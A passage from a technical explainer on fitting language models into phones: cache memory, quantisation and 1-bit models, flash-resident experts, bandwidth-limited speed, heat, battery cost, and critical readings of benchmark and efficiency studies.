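- for 32,768 tokens, or roughly 25,000 English words: 147,456 × 32,768 = 4.8 GB

If this model had 4 billion parameters, its weights would take up 2 GB at 4 bits each. The cache would become larger than the weights after about 13,600 tokens, and at 32,768 tokens the weights and cache together would need 6.8 GB. A phone could therefore load the model but run out of memory partway through a long document.

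Designers can shrink every factor in the formula, and most often they reduce the number of key-value heads. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, 16 query heads share 4 key-value heads, according to Qwen, so the cache is a quarter the size it would be if each query head had its own. Storing the numbers at 8 bits halves the cache again, and Google's memory figures for Gemma 4 are based on an 8-bit cache.

Local attention reduces the number of tokens whose keys and values are stored. A local layer uses only a fixed window of recent text, so it can discard older keys and values. Gemma 4 E2B has four local layers for each global layer, which uses the whole text, and the other Gemma 4 models have five. Suppose the 36-layer model had 30 local layers with a window of 1,024 tokens and 6 global ones. At 32,768 tokens, the global layers would take 0.81 GB and the local ones 0.13 GB, for a total of 0.94 GB instead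 of 4.8 GB. The local layers lose direct access to the start of a long document and can get information from it only through the global layers.

Layers can also share a cache. In Gemma 4 E2B, 20 of the 35 layers reuse keys and values from other layers, and in E4B, 18 of the 42 do. With local attention, cache sharing and 8-bit storage, E4B's cache takes up 0.14 GB at 32,000 tokens, about 1/34 the size of the cache in the example.

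The larger Gemma 4 models instead reduce the factor of 2 by using the global layers' keys as values too. This saves 37.5% of the global cache rather than 50%, probably because Google encodes a token's position in a quarter of each key. That quarter no longer matches the value, so the cache has to hold both versions of it and stores 1.25 lists instead of 2. Google left this method out of E2B and E4B, the two models it designed for phones.

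Qwen3.5-4B avoids most of the cache in a different way. Only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 compress all the text so far into a record that takes up a few tens of megabytes however long the text gets. This record must lose some detail as the text grows, which is a good reason to keep some ordinary layers. The 8 ordinary layers need 2 × 8 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 32,768 bytes per token at 16 bits, or 1.07 GB for 32,768 tokens. The model's advertised limit of 262,144 tokens would need 8.6 GB, so a 12 GB phone can't reach it unless the software compresses the cache further.

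### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Quantisation replaces each weight with a small whole number and stores one scale for a group of weights. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group, ignoring its sign, is 0.70, dividing it by 7 gives a scale of 0.10. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result and stores it. When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored number by the scale to recover an approximate weight.

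| Original weight | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.07 | −0.70 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored 4-bit number | 4 | −1 | 1 | −7 | 3 | 0 |
| Recovered weight | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

No weight here changes by more than 0.03, but a single large weight would make the errors much larger. If the fourth weight were −2.10, the scale would have to be 0.30. The first and fifth weights would become 0.30, and the other three would become zero.

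Small groups limit this damage, because an unusually large weight reduces precision only within its own group. But each group needs its own scale, which takes up space. If 32 weights share a 16-bit scale, the scale adds half a bit to each, so "4-bit" weights take up 4.5 bits. Many quantised models also store their most sensitive parts at higher precision. PrismML says a good 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 18 GB, which works out to 5.3 bits per weight.

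Google's phone format for Gemma 4 mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights. It reduces the E2B model from 4.6 to 0.8 GB, or 2.8 bits per weight on average. It also rounds intermediate results to 8 bits. Google compressed the image and audio encoders too. At 8 bits, the image encoder needs 200 MB to run instead of 400 MB. The audio encoder takes up 87 MB, down from 390 MB in the previous generation, partly because it has fewer than half as many parameters.

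Anyone with the weights can quantise a finished model, often on a single machine. The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest available value. Better methods run some sample text through the model and choose the scales and roundings that keep each layer's output close to the original. They may round a weight to a value other than the nearest if this cancels an error from another weight.

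Quantisation-aware training, which Google used for Gemma 4, uses rounded weights during training. The software keeps a precise copy of each weight, makes predictions with the rounded version, and applies corrections to the precise copy. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, which would normally prevent the software from working out a correction, so it ignores the rounding at that step. Over many steps, the weights settle at values where rounding does less harm. This takes training data and much more computation, so the developer usually does it.

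The heavy training that makes small models good also makes them harder to quantise afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) measured this by fitting a formula to more than 465 training runs. The loss added by quantising a finished model rises with the number of training tokens, falls with the number of parameters and shrinks quickly with each extra bit. Beyond some point, more training text makes the quantised model worse, even though it still improves the original. The noise experiments by Springer and colleagues support this finding, since rounding, like noise, disturbs the weights.

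By this formula, a model as heavily trained as LFM3-1.7B should be unusually sensitive to quantisation. But the models in the 2024 study had at most 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. In Ren's clinical test, Gemma 4 E4B did no worse at 4 bits than at 16. The formula also covers only quantisation after training, and its result is a good reason to include rounding during training.

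### Bonsai 27B

If a larger model tolerates coarser rounding, it may be better to compress a large model drastically than a small one slightly. PrismML tried an extreme version of this with Bonsai 27B, released in July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Bonsai is a compressed form of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight.

One version is ternary, so each weight can only be −1, 0 or +1 times the scale of its group. The other has 1-bit weights, which can only be −1 or +1 times the scale. The row of six weights from the earlier example might then become:

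| Original weight | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.07 | −0.70 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary, scale 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | −0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1-bit, scale 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

In the 1-bit row, weights of 0.01 and 0.42 end up with the same magnitude. Rounding an ordinary model's weights this crudely normally ruins it, so a usable 1-bit model needs weights chosen to work together as 1-bit values.

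A ternary weight has three possible values, so it carries 1.58 bits of information. PrismML gives an average of 1.71 bits per weight for the ternary version and 1.125 for the 1-bit version. That leaves about 0.125 bits per weight for the scale in each version, which implies one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights. For 27 billion weights, these averages give 5.8 and 3.8 GB, close to the published sizes of 5.9 and 3.9 GB. PrismML uses the low-bit format throughout the language model, including the embedding tables, and stores the part that processes images at 4 bits.

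Only the 1-bit version fits the 6 GB budget with usable room left over, about 2.1 GB for the cache and everything else. Bonsai accepts 262,000 tokens, but a phone almost certainly can't hold that many. Even if Bonsai's cache needed only as much memory per token as Qwen3.5-4B's does at 16 bits, 64,000 tokens would fill the 2.1 GB, and a model of Bonsai's size normally needs more per token.

PrismML tested both versions on 15 benchmarks, with the model reasoning before it answered.

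| Tests | Original at 16 bits | Ternary | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding (3) | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Tool use (2) | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions (2) | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (2) | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Images (2) | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| Average of all 15 | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

In PrismML's table, tool-use scores fall 6 points below full precision for the ternary version and 14 points for the 1-bit version, the one that fits on a phone. PrismML nevertheless describes tool use as staying "within a few points of full precision". The 1-bit version misses 34% of the points on these tests, up from 20% at full precision. This is a serious loss for a model that PrismML promotes for long tasks with many tool calls, where one bad call can spoil the rest.

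The overall average also understates the damage, because seven of the 15 tests cover mathematics and coding, where the model lost least. On the other eight, the average falls from 78.5 to 72.0 for the ternary version and 66.2 for the 1-bit version. The mathematics scores may have held up partly because the tests include GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Strong models had nearly mastered GSM8K well before 2026, so a model can lose some ability without losing many points on it.

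It is still remarkable that a model can lose 93% of its size and keep most of its scores. PrismML reports that the smallest conventional version of the same model takes up 2.5 times as much memory as the 1-bit version and scores much lower. For a phone owner, though, the main alternative is a smaller model at 4 bits. A 4-bit model with about 7 billion parameters would take up the same 3.9 GB, but PrismML's table doesn't include one. Without that comparison, the scores show how well the compression works but not whether a compressed 27-billion-parameter model is the best use of the space.

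### Keeping most of the model in storage

Phones have much more flash storage than working memory. Yao notes that 256 GB or more is now common, so storing a 15 GB model is easy. But flash is slow to read, and a model needs its weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models reduce the problem because they use only some of their weights at a time. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 16.2 GB of quantised weights but uses only 2.8 GB for any one token. If the phone could always have the right 2.8 GB in memory, it could leave the rest in storage.

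The main problem is knowing early enough which weights to fetch. Google, Apple and ModelBest have each found a different answer.

| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters used at a time | When the phone finds out what to fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5 billion | 2.3 billion | As soon as it has the token |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (Apple) | 20 billion | 1 to 4 billion | After reading the prompt, then at intervals |
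| MiniCPM-V 4.7 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | By prediction, one layer ahead |

**Per-layer embeddings.** The extra embedding tables in Gemma 4 E2B give each layer its own list of numbers for every token. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) explains how a layer uses this list. The layer first calculates its normal output, which determines how much of each number in the list is let through. It then converts the result to the model's usual width and adds it to the output. The same token can therefore contribute different information at different layers, depending on the context.

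The tables hold about 8,900 parameters for each token in the vocabulary. At 4 bits each, the phone has to read less than 5 KB per token. The entries it needs depend only on the token itself, so they can be identified before the first layer starts. This makes the tables well suited to slow storage. Google's memory figures appear to leave them out, since the 4.6 GB listed at 16 bits is exactly what the 2.3 billion effective parameters need, while the whole model would need about 10 GB.

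The tables may not be the best way to use the idea. EmbeddingGemma 2, a Google model that turns text, images and sound into lists of numbers for search, began as a Gemma 4 model. Schechter Vera and colleagues removed the extra tables and had each layer calculate its list from the token's main embedding, which used fewer resources and improved the results. But a search model doesn't have to write text or recall facts, and the tables may matter more for a model that does.

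Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, a closed model, chooses its experts for the whole prompt. Apple announced it in June 2026 as the more capable of its two new on-device models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists Macs and the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air as the devices that get it.

An ordinary mixture of experts has a small router in each layer, which picks new experts for every token. Apple rejected this for a model kept in flash, because moving weights into memory at every token would take too long. Three billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 1.5 GB. If none of those weights could stay in memory, the phone would have to read all 1.5 GB from flash for every token. Generating 15 tokens a second would then require more than 22 GB a second, several times what a phone's storage can deliver.

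Apple's model makes the choice much less often.

1. A small, separate part of the model reads the prompt and selects a set of experts.
2. The phone copies those experts from flash into memory, where they join a large group of shared experts that the model always uses.
3. The combined weights work as an ordinary small model and write the reply.
4. From time to time during a long reply, the model selects its experts again, and the phone replaces those that have changed.

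The large share of permanent experts reduces copying. Apple also sets the number of active parameters for each kind of task. For example, its new voices and dictation use 1 billion, and harder requests can use up to 4 billion. At 4 bits per weight, the active parameters would take up about 0.5 to 2 GB of memory, out of 10 GB in storage.

The disadvantage is that Apple's model can't choose experts for each token. If a request mixes computer code with a letter in French, an ordinary router can switch experts from one token to the next, but Apple's model has to use one set for both, at least until it next selects.

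**Experts loaded by prediction.** In October 2026 ModelBest and OpenBMB released MiniCPM-V 4.7 35B-A3B, an open-weight mixture of experts that chooses experts for every token and still runs from flash. At roughly 4 bits each, its weights take up about 15 GB, nearly twice the memory that Yao thinks a 12 GB phone can spare. When ModelBest loaded each expert only when the model needed it, an iPhone 17 Pro Max generated only 3 tokens a second, which supports Apple's objection.

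ModelBest's software estimates which experts the next layer will need while the current layer is still working, and reads them from flash in the background. It can do this because each layer makes only a modest change to the numbers it receives, so neighbouring layers work on very similar inputs, as 张 (2026) explains in *端侧AI的普惠时代已开启*. When the next layer starts, the model's own router selects the experts to use, and the software reorders the work so that calculation and loading overlap. In most situations, the phone has already loaded more than 80% of the experts it needs. Together with changes to the quantisation and the storage layout of the weights, this made the model about five times as fast.

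The method needs no retraining, and a wrong guess slows the model down but does not change its answer. ModelBest therefore calls the result lossless, but only the loading is lossless, because quantisation has already removed some precision from the weights. A later version exceeds 30 tokens a second, with a loss of accuracy that ModelBest considers almost negligible.

The headline figure of 3 GB for this model is its peak memory use while running, not its size. 雁秋 says this includes the active experts of the current layer, the parts that every token uses, and the key-value cache. The cache grows with the text, so no single figure can hold for every length. 郑 notes in *35B开源模型流畅跑上手机，面壁智能祭出LES提速* that the figure applies to one particular deployment set-up, and that heat and power use in long sessions still need testing.

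An app that includes its own copy of MiniCPM-V 4.7 requires a 15 GB download, and a second app with a different model requires its own download. The phone may also lack the memory to run both models at once. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* argues that these storage and memory limits make it impractical for most apps to supply a model with billions of parameters, and give developers a strong reason to use the one Apple has already installed.

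## What limits speed and battery life on a device?

A model that fits in a phone's memory can still be too slow to use or drain the battery too quickly. The model first processes the prompt and fills the key-value cache, a stage called prefill, and then generates the reply token by token, a stage called decode. Computing power usually limits the speed of prefill, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, usually limits the speed of decode.

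The difference comes from how often the processor has to read the weights from memory. It can hold only a small part of the model at a time, so it has to read the weights again for every pass through the model. In prefill, one pass handles many prompt tokens, so they share a single read. In decode, each token needs its own pass, because the model can't start on a token until it has the one before. A phone running a 2 GB model, such as one with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each, reads 2 GB of weights to process a 500-token prompt in one pass and 1,000 GB to generate a 500-token reply.

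### The limit that bandwidth sets

This gives a simple upper limit for decode:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The A19 Pro chip in the iPhone 17 Pro has a rated memory bandwidth of 76.8 GB a second, according to MacRumors' *What M6 Tells Us About A20* (2026), so it can run a 2 GB model at 38 tokens a second at most. The A20 Pro in the newer iPhone 18 Pro has 50% more bandwidth, according to Apple (2026), which makes about 115 GB a second. Shortly before the launch, MacRumors had forecast only 85 GB a second. Notebookcheck points out that the larger increase fits leaks about a 96-bit memory connection instead of a 64-bit one.

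| Model | Weights read per token | Limit on iPhone 17 Pro (tokens a second) | Limit on iPhone 18 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B at 4 bits | 0.85 GB | 90 | 136 |
| Mixture of experts, 3 billion active at 4 bits, all in memory | 1.5 GB | 51 | 77 |
| 4 billion parameters at 4 bits | 2 GB | 38 | 58 |
| Bonsai 27B, 1-bit | 3.9 GB | 20 | 30 |

A long text lowers these limits, because the phone also has to read the cache for every new token. At 32,768 tokens, if the 4-billion-parameter model had the 4.8 GB cache of the earlier 36-layer example, its limit on the iPhone 17 Pro would fall from 38 to 11 tokens a second. Gemma 4 E4B has a cache of only 0.14 GB at about that length, so its limit would fall from 33 to 31.

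Real speeds are well below the limit set by memory bandwidth. Liquid AI reports 43.6 tokens a second for LFM3-1.7B on an iPhone 17 Pro, about half of what the bandwidth allows if the weights take 4 bits each. The 300-million-parameter model in the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* also reaches about half its limit. It takes up 173 MB and generates 466 tokens a second on an iPad Pro with an M5 chip, so it reads roughly 81 GB a second out of a possible 153.6. Starting the many small calculations in each pass takes up some of the remaining time.

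The two versions of Bonsai 27B provide a check on the rule. The ternary version is 1.5 times the size of the 1-bit version. On an M5 Max, PrismML reports 58 tokens a second for the ternary version and 87 for the 1-bit version, which is 1.5 times as fast. On an Nvidia RTX 5090, the speeds are 134 and 163, a ratio of only 1.2, so reading the weights is not the main limit there. Bandwidth may not fully explain speed on phones either. *«Новый чип A20 Pro — это просто зверь»* (Dexter, 2026) reports an enthusiast's test in which a 27-billion-parameter model ran about twice as fast on an iPhone 18 Pro as on an iPhone 17 Pro. The extra bandwidth accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the stronger graphics processor or better cooling may account for the rest.

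MiniCPM-V 4.7 35B-A3B falls further short of its limit. ModelBest reported 13 tokens a second or more, about a quarter of the 51 that the iPhone 17 Pro's memory bandwidth would allow, because the phone keeps most of the experts in flash. If the flash delivers 4 GB a second and 0.3 GB of the 1.5 GB needed for a token is not yet in memory, fetching it takes 75 milliseconds, which caps the speed at 13 tokens a second. Reading all 1.5 GB from memory would take 20 milliseconds. Predicting which experts will be needed lets the phone calculate while it fetches, but the same bytes still have to come from flash. At 30 tokens a second, the speed of ModelBest's later version, such a phone could fetch at most about 0.13 GB per token.

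### Comparing bandwidth with computing power

Engineers use the roofline method to work out which of the two limits applies:

calculation speed = the lower of peak computing speed and (operations per byte × bandwidth)

Decoding takes two operations per weight for each token. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so that is about one operation per byte of weights, or about four with 4-bit weights.

*RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many operations a chip must perform per byte read from memory before computing power limits its speed. The threshold is 9 for a Raspberry Pi 5 (a small hobby computer), 25 for Apple's M1 Pro laptop chip and 38 for an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. Decode with 16-bit weights performs only about one operation per byte, so it can use about 4% of the M1 Pro's computing power. In prefill, many tokens share each read of the weights, so a prompt of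 about 26 tokens is enough to reach the M1 Pro's computing limit.

Bi and colleagues then compared several kinds of task. Tasks with short prompts and long replies, such as creative writing, left most of the computing power idle and gained most from quantisation. Tasks with long prompts and short replies, such as summarising, came closest to the processor's limit and gained less. They attribute this to the extra attention calculations that a long text requires during decode. However, they timed the tasks from end to end, so the efficient prefill of a long prompt probably explains part of the difference.

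They also found that operations per byte peaked at three to five layers. This doesn't justify building such shallow models, since the MNN team got much better test scores from 28 layers than from 16. A design that compresses the keys and values did better than ordinary attention or shared key-value heads, but the models compared came from different developers and differed in other ways. None of the tests used a phone.

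### Measured speeds

The MNN team measured prefill and decode separately, with 512 tokens each, on two recent chips.

| Device | Processor | Prefill (tokens a second) | Decode (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPad Pro, M5 | Graphics | 8,721 | 466 |
| iPad Pro, M5 | General-purpose | 2,228 | 231 |
| Android, Snapdragon 8 Gen 5 | Graphics | 3,403 | 138 |
| Android, Snapdragon 8 Gen 5 | General-purpose | 930 | 251 |

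On both devices, the GPU processed the prompt about four times as fast as the CPU, but on the Android device the CPU generated the reply almost twice as fast. Both processors use the same memory, so the GPU was probably slower because handing it each step takes a fixed amount of time, which is large compared with the few milliseconds of work per token. With Qwen3-0.6B, a model twice the size, the CPU's lead shrank from 82% to 35%.

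The MNN team gave no speeds for the neural processor, the part of a chip built for AI calculations. Most commercial phone systems use it because it takes less energy than the graphics processor, according to *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's tests, prefill was 15 to 25 times as fast as decode. Fast computation does little for decode if the memory is slow. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested a Hailo-10H, a neural processor rated at 40 trillion operations a second, on a Raspberry Pi 5. It wrote 6.9 tokens a second with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so a 564-token reply took over a minute.

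Larger models on ordinary phones are much slower than the MNN model. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the general-purpose processor of a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, with prompts and replies of about 100 tokens. The researchers judged models of up to about 3 billion parameters fast enough for conversation. Models with 8 and 9 billion parameters took well over 10 seconds per reply, mostly in decode. Conditions were favourable, since the phone had 200 seconds to cool between runs.

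Prefill matters more when the prompt is a document. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026), which describes a word game built around small models, reports that Gemma 4 E2B processed about 400 prompt tokens a second on the CPU of a Google Pixel 7 Pro. A 4,000-token document would therefore take about 10 seconds to process. If the model is not already in memory, loading it adds about another 10 seconds.

### Speculative decoding

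Decode leaves computing power idle, and a phone can use it for speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, as it would process a prompt. The main model keeps the tokens before the first mistake and replaces the wrong token with its own choice. If the main model always picks its most likely token, the final text is the same as it would be without the draft model.

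Suppose the main model takes 26 milliseconds per token, roughly the minimum for a 2 GB model on an iPhone 17 Pro, and a draft model one-tenth the size takes 2.6 milliseconds.

- Drafting four tokens takes 10 milliseconds and checking them takes 26, for a total of 36.
- If the main model accepts three and corrects the fourth, the phone gets four tokens in 36 milliseconds instead of 104.
- If the first guess is wrong, it gets one token in 36 milliseconds instead of 26.

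In practice, checking a block takes longer than one ordinary step. The MNN team used a draft model that proposes a whole block at once. On the iPad, each round produced 4.57 tokens on average and took as long as 2.8 ordinary steps, so decoding was 1.65 times as fast. On the Android device, a round produced almost as many tokens but took as long as four ordinary steps, so decoding was only 1.15 times as fast. Chat was harder to predict than code, with about 3.5 tokens per round compared with 5.7. As a result, speculative decoding made chat 12% slower and code 38% faster on the Android device. Mixture-of-experts models also tend to gain less, because the tokens in a block may need different experts and the phone has to read every expert they need.

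### Heat

Phones have no fan, so a chip that works hard for more than a minute or two usually has to slow down to stay cool. Zou and colleagues give 42°C as the highest comfortable temperature for the back of a phone.

Tummalapalli and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on an iPhone 16 Pro to generate the same 819-token essay 20 times, pausing one second between runs. Speed peaked at 40.5 tokens a second, fell to about 25 within a few runs and ended at 23.7. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed much less, from 12.2 to about 10.4 tokens a second, but the researchers had turned its screen off and limited how much of the prompt it processed at once, after earlier runs with ordinary settings had overheated it. They tested only one phone of each kind, with different software on each, so the results are weak evidence about which brand handles heat better.

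A speed measured on a cold phone can be nearly twice what the phone manages in a long session. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) tested training, which is heavier work than writing replies. Training began at 166 tokens a second and settled at 83 to 89, with most of the slowdown in the first few minutes. Pausing for one or three seconds between steps, or working in bursts, reduced the amount of training done per hour.

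Better cooling would raise sustained speed. In the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple put the chip beside the memory to improve heat flow. Apple claims up to 40% better sustained performance than the previous generation, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Max Benchmarks Reveal A20 Pro Speed* (2026), but that figure is not specific to language models.

### What a reply costs in battery

Generating the 20 essays drained the iPhone 16 Pro's battery from 100% to 95%. Each essay used about 0.25% of a charge, so a full charge would cover about 400. The run took 11 minutes, and at that rate nonstop writing would empty the battery in under four hours. These estimates are rough because they depend on one small change in the battery reading.

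Tummalapalli and colleagues reported an average power of 1.59 watts and an energy use of 0.1464 joules per token on the Galaxy S24 Ultra. The phone's battery holds 5,000 mAh at about 3.85 volts, or about 69,000 joules.

1. Writing a reply of 646 tokens takes 646 × 0.1464 = 95 joules.
2. As a share of the battery, that is 95 ÷ 69,000 = 0.14%.

Yet the battery lost 7% over 20 replies, or 0.35% each. The difference comes from prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt. With the settings that kept the phone cool, reading a 258-token prompt took 91 seconds and writing the reply took 60. At 1.59 watts, the two stages together use 240 joules, or 0.35% of the battery. Better software would read the prompt much faster, but a figure for energy per written token can still leave out a large part of the energy used.

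The Hailo board held its speed without overheating, at a reported 1.87 watts for the whole system. That number is doubtful because the same paper lists about 3.5 watts for the system at idle.

Models with more active parameters use more energy per token, because the phone has to move and multiply more weights. Ehsani and colleagues found that OLMoE, a mixture of experts that stores 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token, needed about as much energy as an ordinary model with 1 to 2 billion. Switching between two 4-bit formats made almost no difference to energy use.

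A phone can also save energy by running more slowly. Higher chip frequencies need higher voltages, so power rises faster than speed. Zou and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, found that slowing decode by 20% on a phone produced 40% more tokens per joule. People read only about 4.8 tokens a second on average, so many would not notice the slowdown. Their software, which sets chip frequencies automatically, improved tokens per joule by up to 65% on phones. The saving for the whole device was at most 11%, since the screen and other parts also use power.

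### Why reasoning is expensive on a phone

Slower decoding is acceptable for a reply that someone reads as it appears, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer starts. At the hot iPhone 16 Pro's 23.7 tokens a second, 8,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than five and a half minutes, and the growing cache slows decoding further. At 0.25% of the battery per 819 tokens, that reasoning would use about 2.4% of a charge, so a full charge would cover only about 40 such answers.

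Servers handle long replies more efficiently than phones because they can decode for many users in one pass, reading the weights once for all of them. A phone normally has one user, so it has to read the weights again for every reasoning token. Speculative decoding recovers some of the lost efficiency, particularly for mathematics and code.

Ordinary speed tests leave out the time a model spends on long reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* ranks models on the iPhone 17 Pro and Galaxy S26 Ultra by the time they take to read 1,024 tokens and write 256. Liquid AI collected the measurements and Artificial Analysis validated them. A model can rank well and still keep its user waiting for minutes if it reasons at length. Artificial Analysis therefore also limits the text to 16,000 tokens in its ability tests, counts how often a model reaches the limit without finishing,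 and publishes a separate score with a time limit of one minute. Even at LFM3-1.7B's 43.6 tokens a second, a minute allows only about 2,600 tokens.

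## How well do small models do real work?

Small models do best on narrow tasks whose results software can check, particularly after fine-tuning on examples of the task. They do much worse at long chains of actions, and they often break strict output formats unless software enforces them. Ordinary one-off questions fall in between. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford University, found that a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025 could answer about half of them acceptably. The study is better known for a much higher figure, that local models can handle 88.7% of such questions.

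### A million questions

The researchers gave more than 20 local models about a million queries, each needing a single reply. Half came from WildChat, a collection of prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. Most of the others came from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions mainly about science, mathematics and computing. About 38,500 were multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. The models ran on eight kinds of chip, from the M4 Max in Apple's desktop computers to data-centre processors.

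For questions with a known answer, a correct reply counted as a success. For chat, a language model compared each reply with one from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and a win or a tie counted as a success. The best single local model succeeded on 23.2% of queries in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025.

Intelligence per watt is the share of queries a model answers successfully, divided by the average power the chip draws. The published results imply these sums:

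- 2023, Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000: 0.232 ÷ 293 watts = 0.00079
- 2025, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on an M4 Max: 0.713 ÷ 171 watts = 0.0042

That is a 5.3-fold improvement in two years. The success rate rose by a factor of 3.1, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit to better models, and power fell by a factor of 1.7, which they credit to better hardware. These two effects can't be fully separated, because the power a chip draws also depends on the model it runs.

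### What the 88.7% rests on

The 88.7% figure is the share of queries that at least one of the local models answered successfully, and no single model reached it.

| Local model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4% |
| Best model for each query | 88.7% |

Users can't choose this way unless they already know which answer is right. Choosing among many models also raises the score by luck. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and if 20 models guessed independently at random on a ten-option question, at least one would be right about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real models know a lot and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck explains much less of their actual result. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge the effect, and it helped the local models beat a choice of three leading closed models on three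 of the four question sets.

The definition of "local" is also generous, covering any model with up to 20 billion active parameters, however many it has in total. GPT-OSS-120B takes up about 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the researchers ran it on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. The rise from 23.2% to 71.3% therefore partly reflects a move from a 24 GB graphics card to a much larger machine. The 2023 figure may also be too low, because the study lists that year's model as Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1, the name of the base version, and base models follow instructions poorly. The relevant results for an ordinary laptop are those for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, though small models have improved since the study's cut-off in October 2025.

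The chat results are hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 89.2% of chat queries, while GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, succeeded on 81.9%. This is more likely because the judge rewarded a certain style than because GPT-OSS-120B was the better assistant. Nearly half of the chat queries were about arts, entertainment, sport or media, where there is often no single right answer.

The study's figures for reasoning questions are inconsistent. The 88.7% figure is based on at least one local model solving 88.3% of the NaturalReasoning questions, but the study's breakdown by subject puts that share at 63.0%. In architecture and engineering, the share is about 41%, compared with 99% for chat queries in the same field.

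The researchers also removed non-English chat queries. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know about the spelling, sounds and grammar that young children learn at school. Qwen3.5-9B scored 91.7% on English and 51.9% on Kiswahili, and Gemma 4 E2B scored 73.0% and 40.7%. The questions about Kiswahili were in English, so working entirely in Kiswahili would probably be harder.

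### Phones, agents and energy

On an iPhone 16 Pro, Qwen3-4B at 4 bits answered 38.0% of a sample of the queries, compared with 44.5% on the Mac. The phone took 37 seconds per query and the Mac 3.5. The phone drew much less power, so its intelligence per watt was seven times higher. Its energy advantage was smaller because each query took longer. It used about 350 joules per query (9.5 watts × 36.8 seconds), compared with 840 for the Mac. The phone results need some caution, because the study also reports running this model on the phone at 16 bits, when the weights alone would fill its 8 GB of memory.

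Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested models on two sets of multi-step tasks. GAIA has questions that require tools such as web search, and TerminalBench has jobs for a computer's command line. MiniMax-M2.5, which the researchers compressed to fit the 128 GB Mac, completed 14.2% of the GAIA tasks and 37.5% of the TerminalBench ones. In a data centre, the same model completed 16.4% and 39.7%, so moving it to the Mac lowered its score by only 2.2 percentage points on each set. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-30B, completed only 6.4% of the GAIA tasks on the Mac. The test did not include the best closed models, so it doesn't show how small models compare with them.

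The study found that data-centre chips deliver at least 1.4 times as much intelligence per watt as local chips running the same model. That comparison is doubtful. The published figures imply that the Mac drew about 350 watts and Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip about 250, yet the study lists 145 watts as the bottom of its chips' power range. At 145 watts, the Mac would have higher intelligence per watt than the B200.

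Data centres still use much less energy per query because they can answer many at once. The figures imply that Qwen3-8B uses about 15,000 joules per query on the Mac and 6,500 on a B200 handling one query at a time, but only 548 when the B200 handles 64 together. Even if the Mac really drew only 145 watts, it would use about 11 times as much energy per query as the B200 handling 64.

Routing, which means sending each query to the smallest model that can handle it, still saved energy in a simulation of 80 million queries. The researchers divided the queries between four small models on Macs and Qwen3-235B on data-centre chips that answered 16 at a time. Compared with sending everything to the large model:

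- perfect routing used 80.4% less energy and 77.3% less computation
- a router that was right 80% of the time used 64.3% and 61.8% less
- a router that was right 60% of the time used 48.4% and 46.7% less

The simulated savings in money were slightly smaller. The energy saving comes from using a smaller model, and running that model in a data centre could save even more. The simulation sends every misrouted query to the large model, so a mistake wastes energy but never produces a bad answer. A real router will sometimes send a hard question to a small model and pass on its wrong answer.

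### Inside a working product

Software uses models for more than answering single questions. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the five jobs a home-automation system gives its language model. They used the system's real instructions and device lists from a house and an office. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

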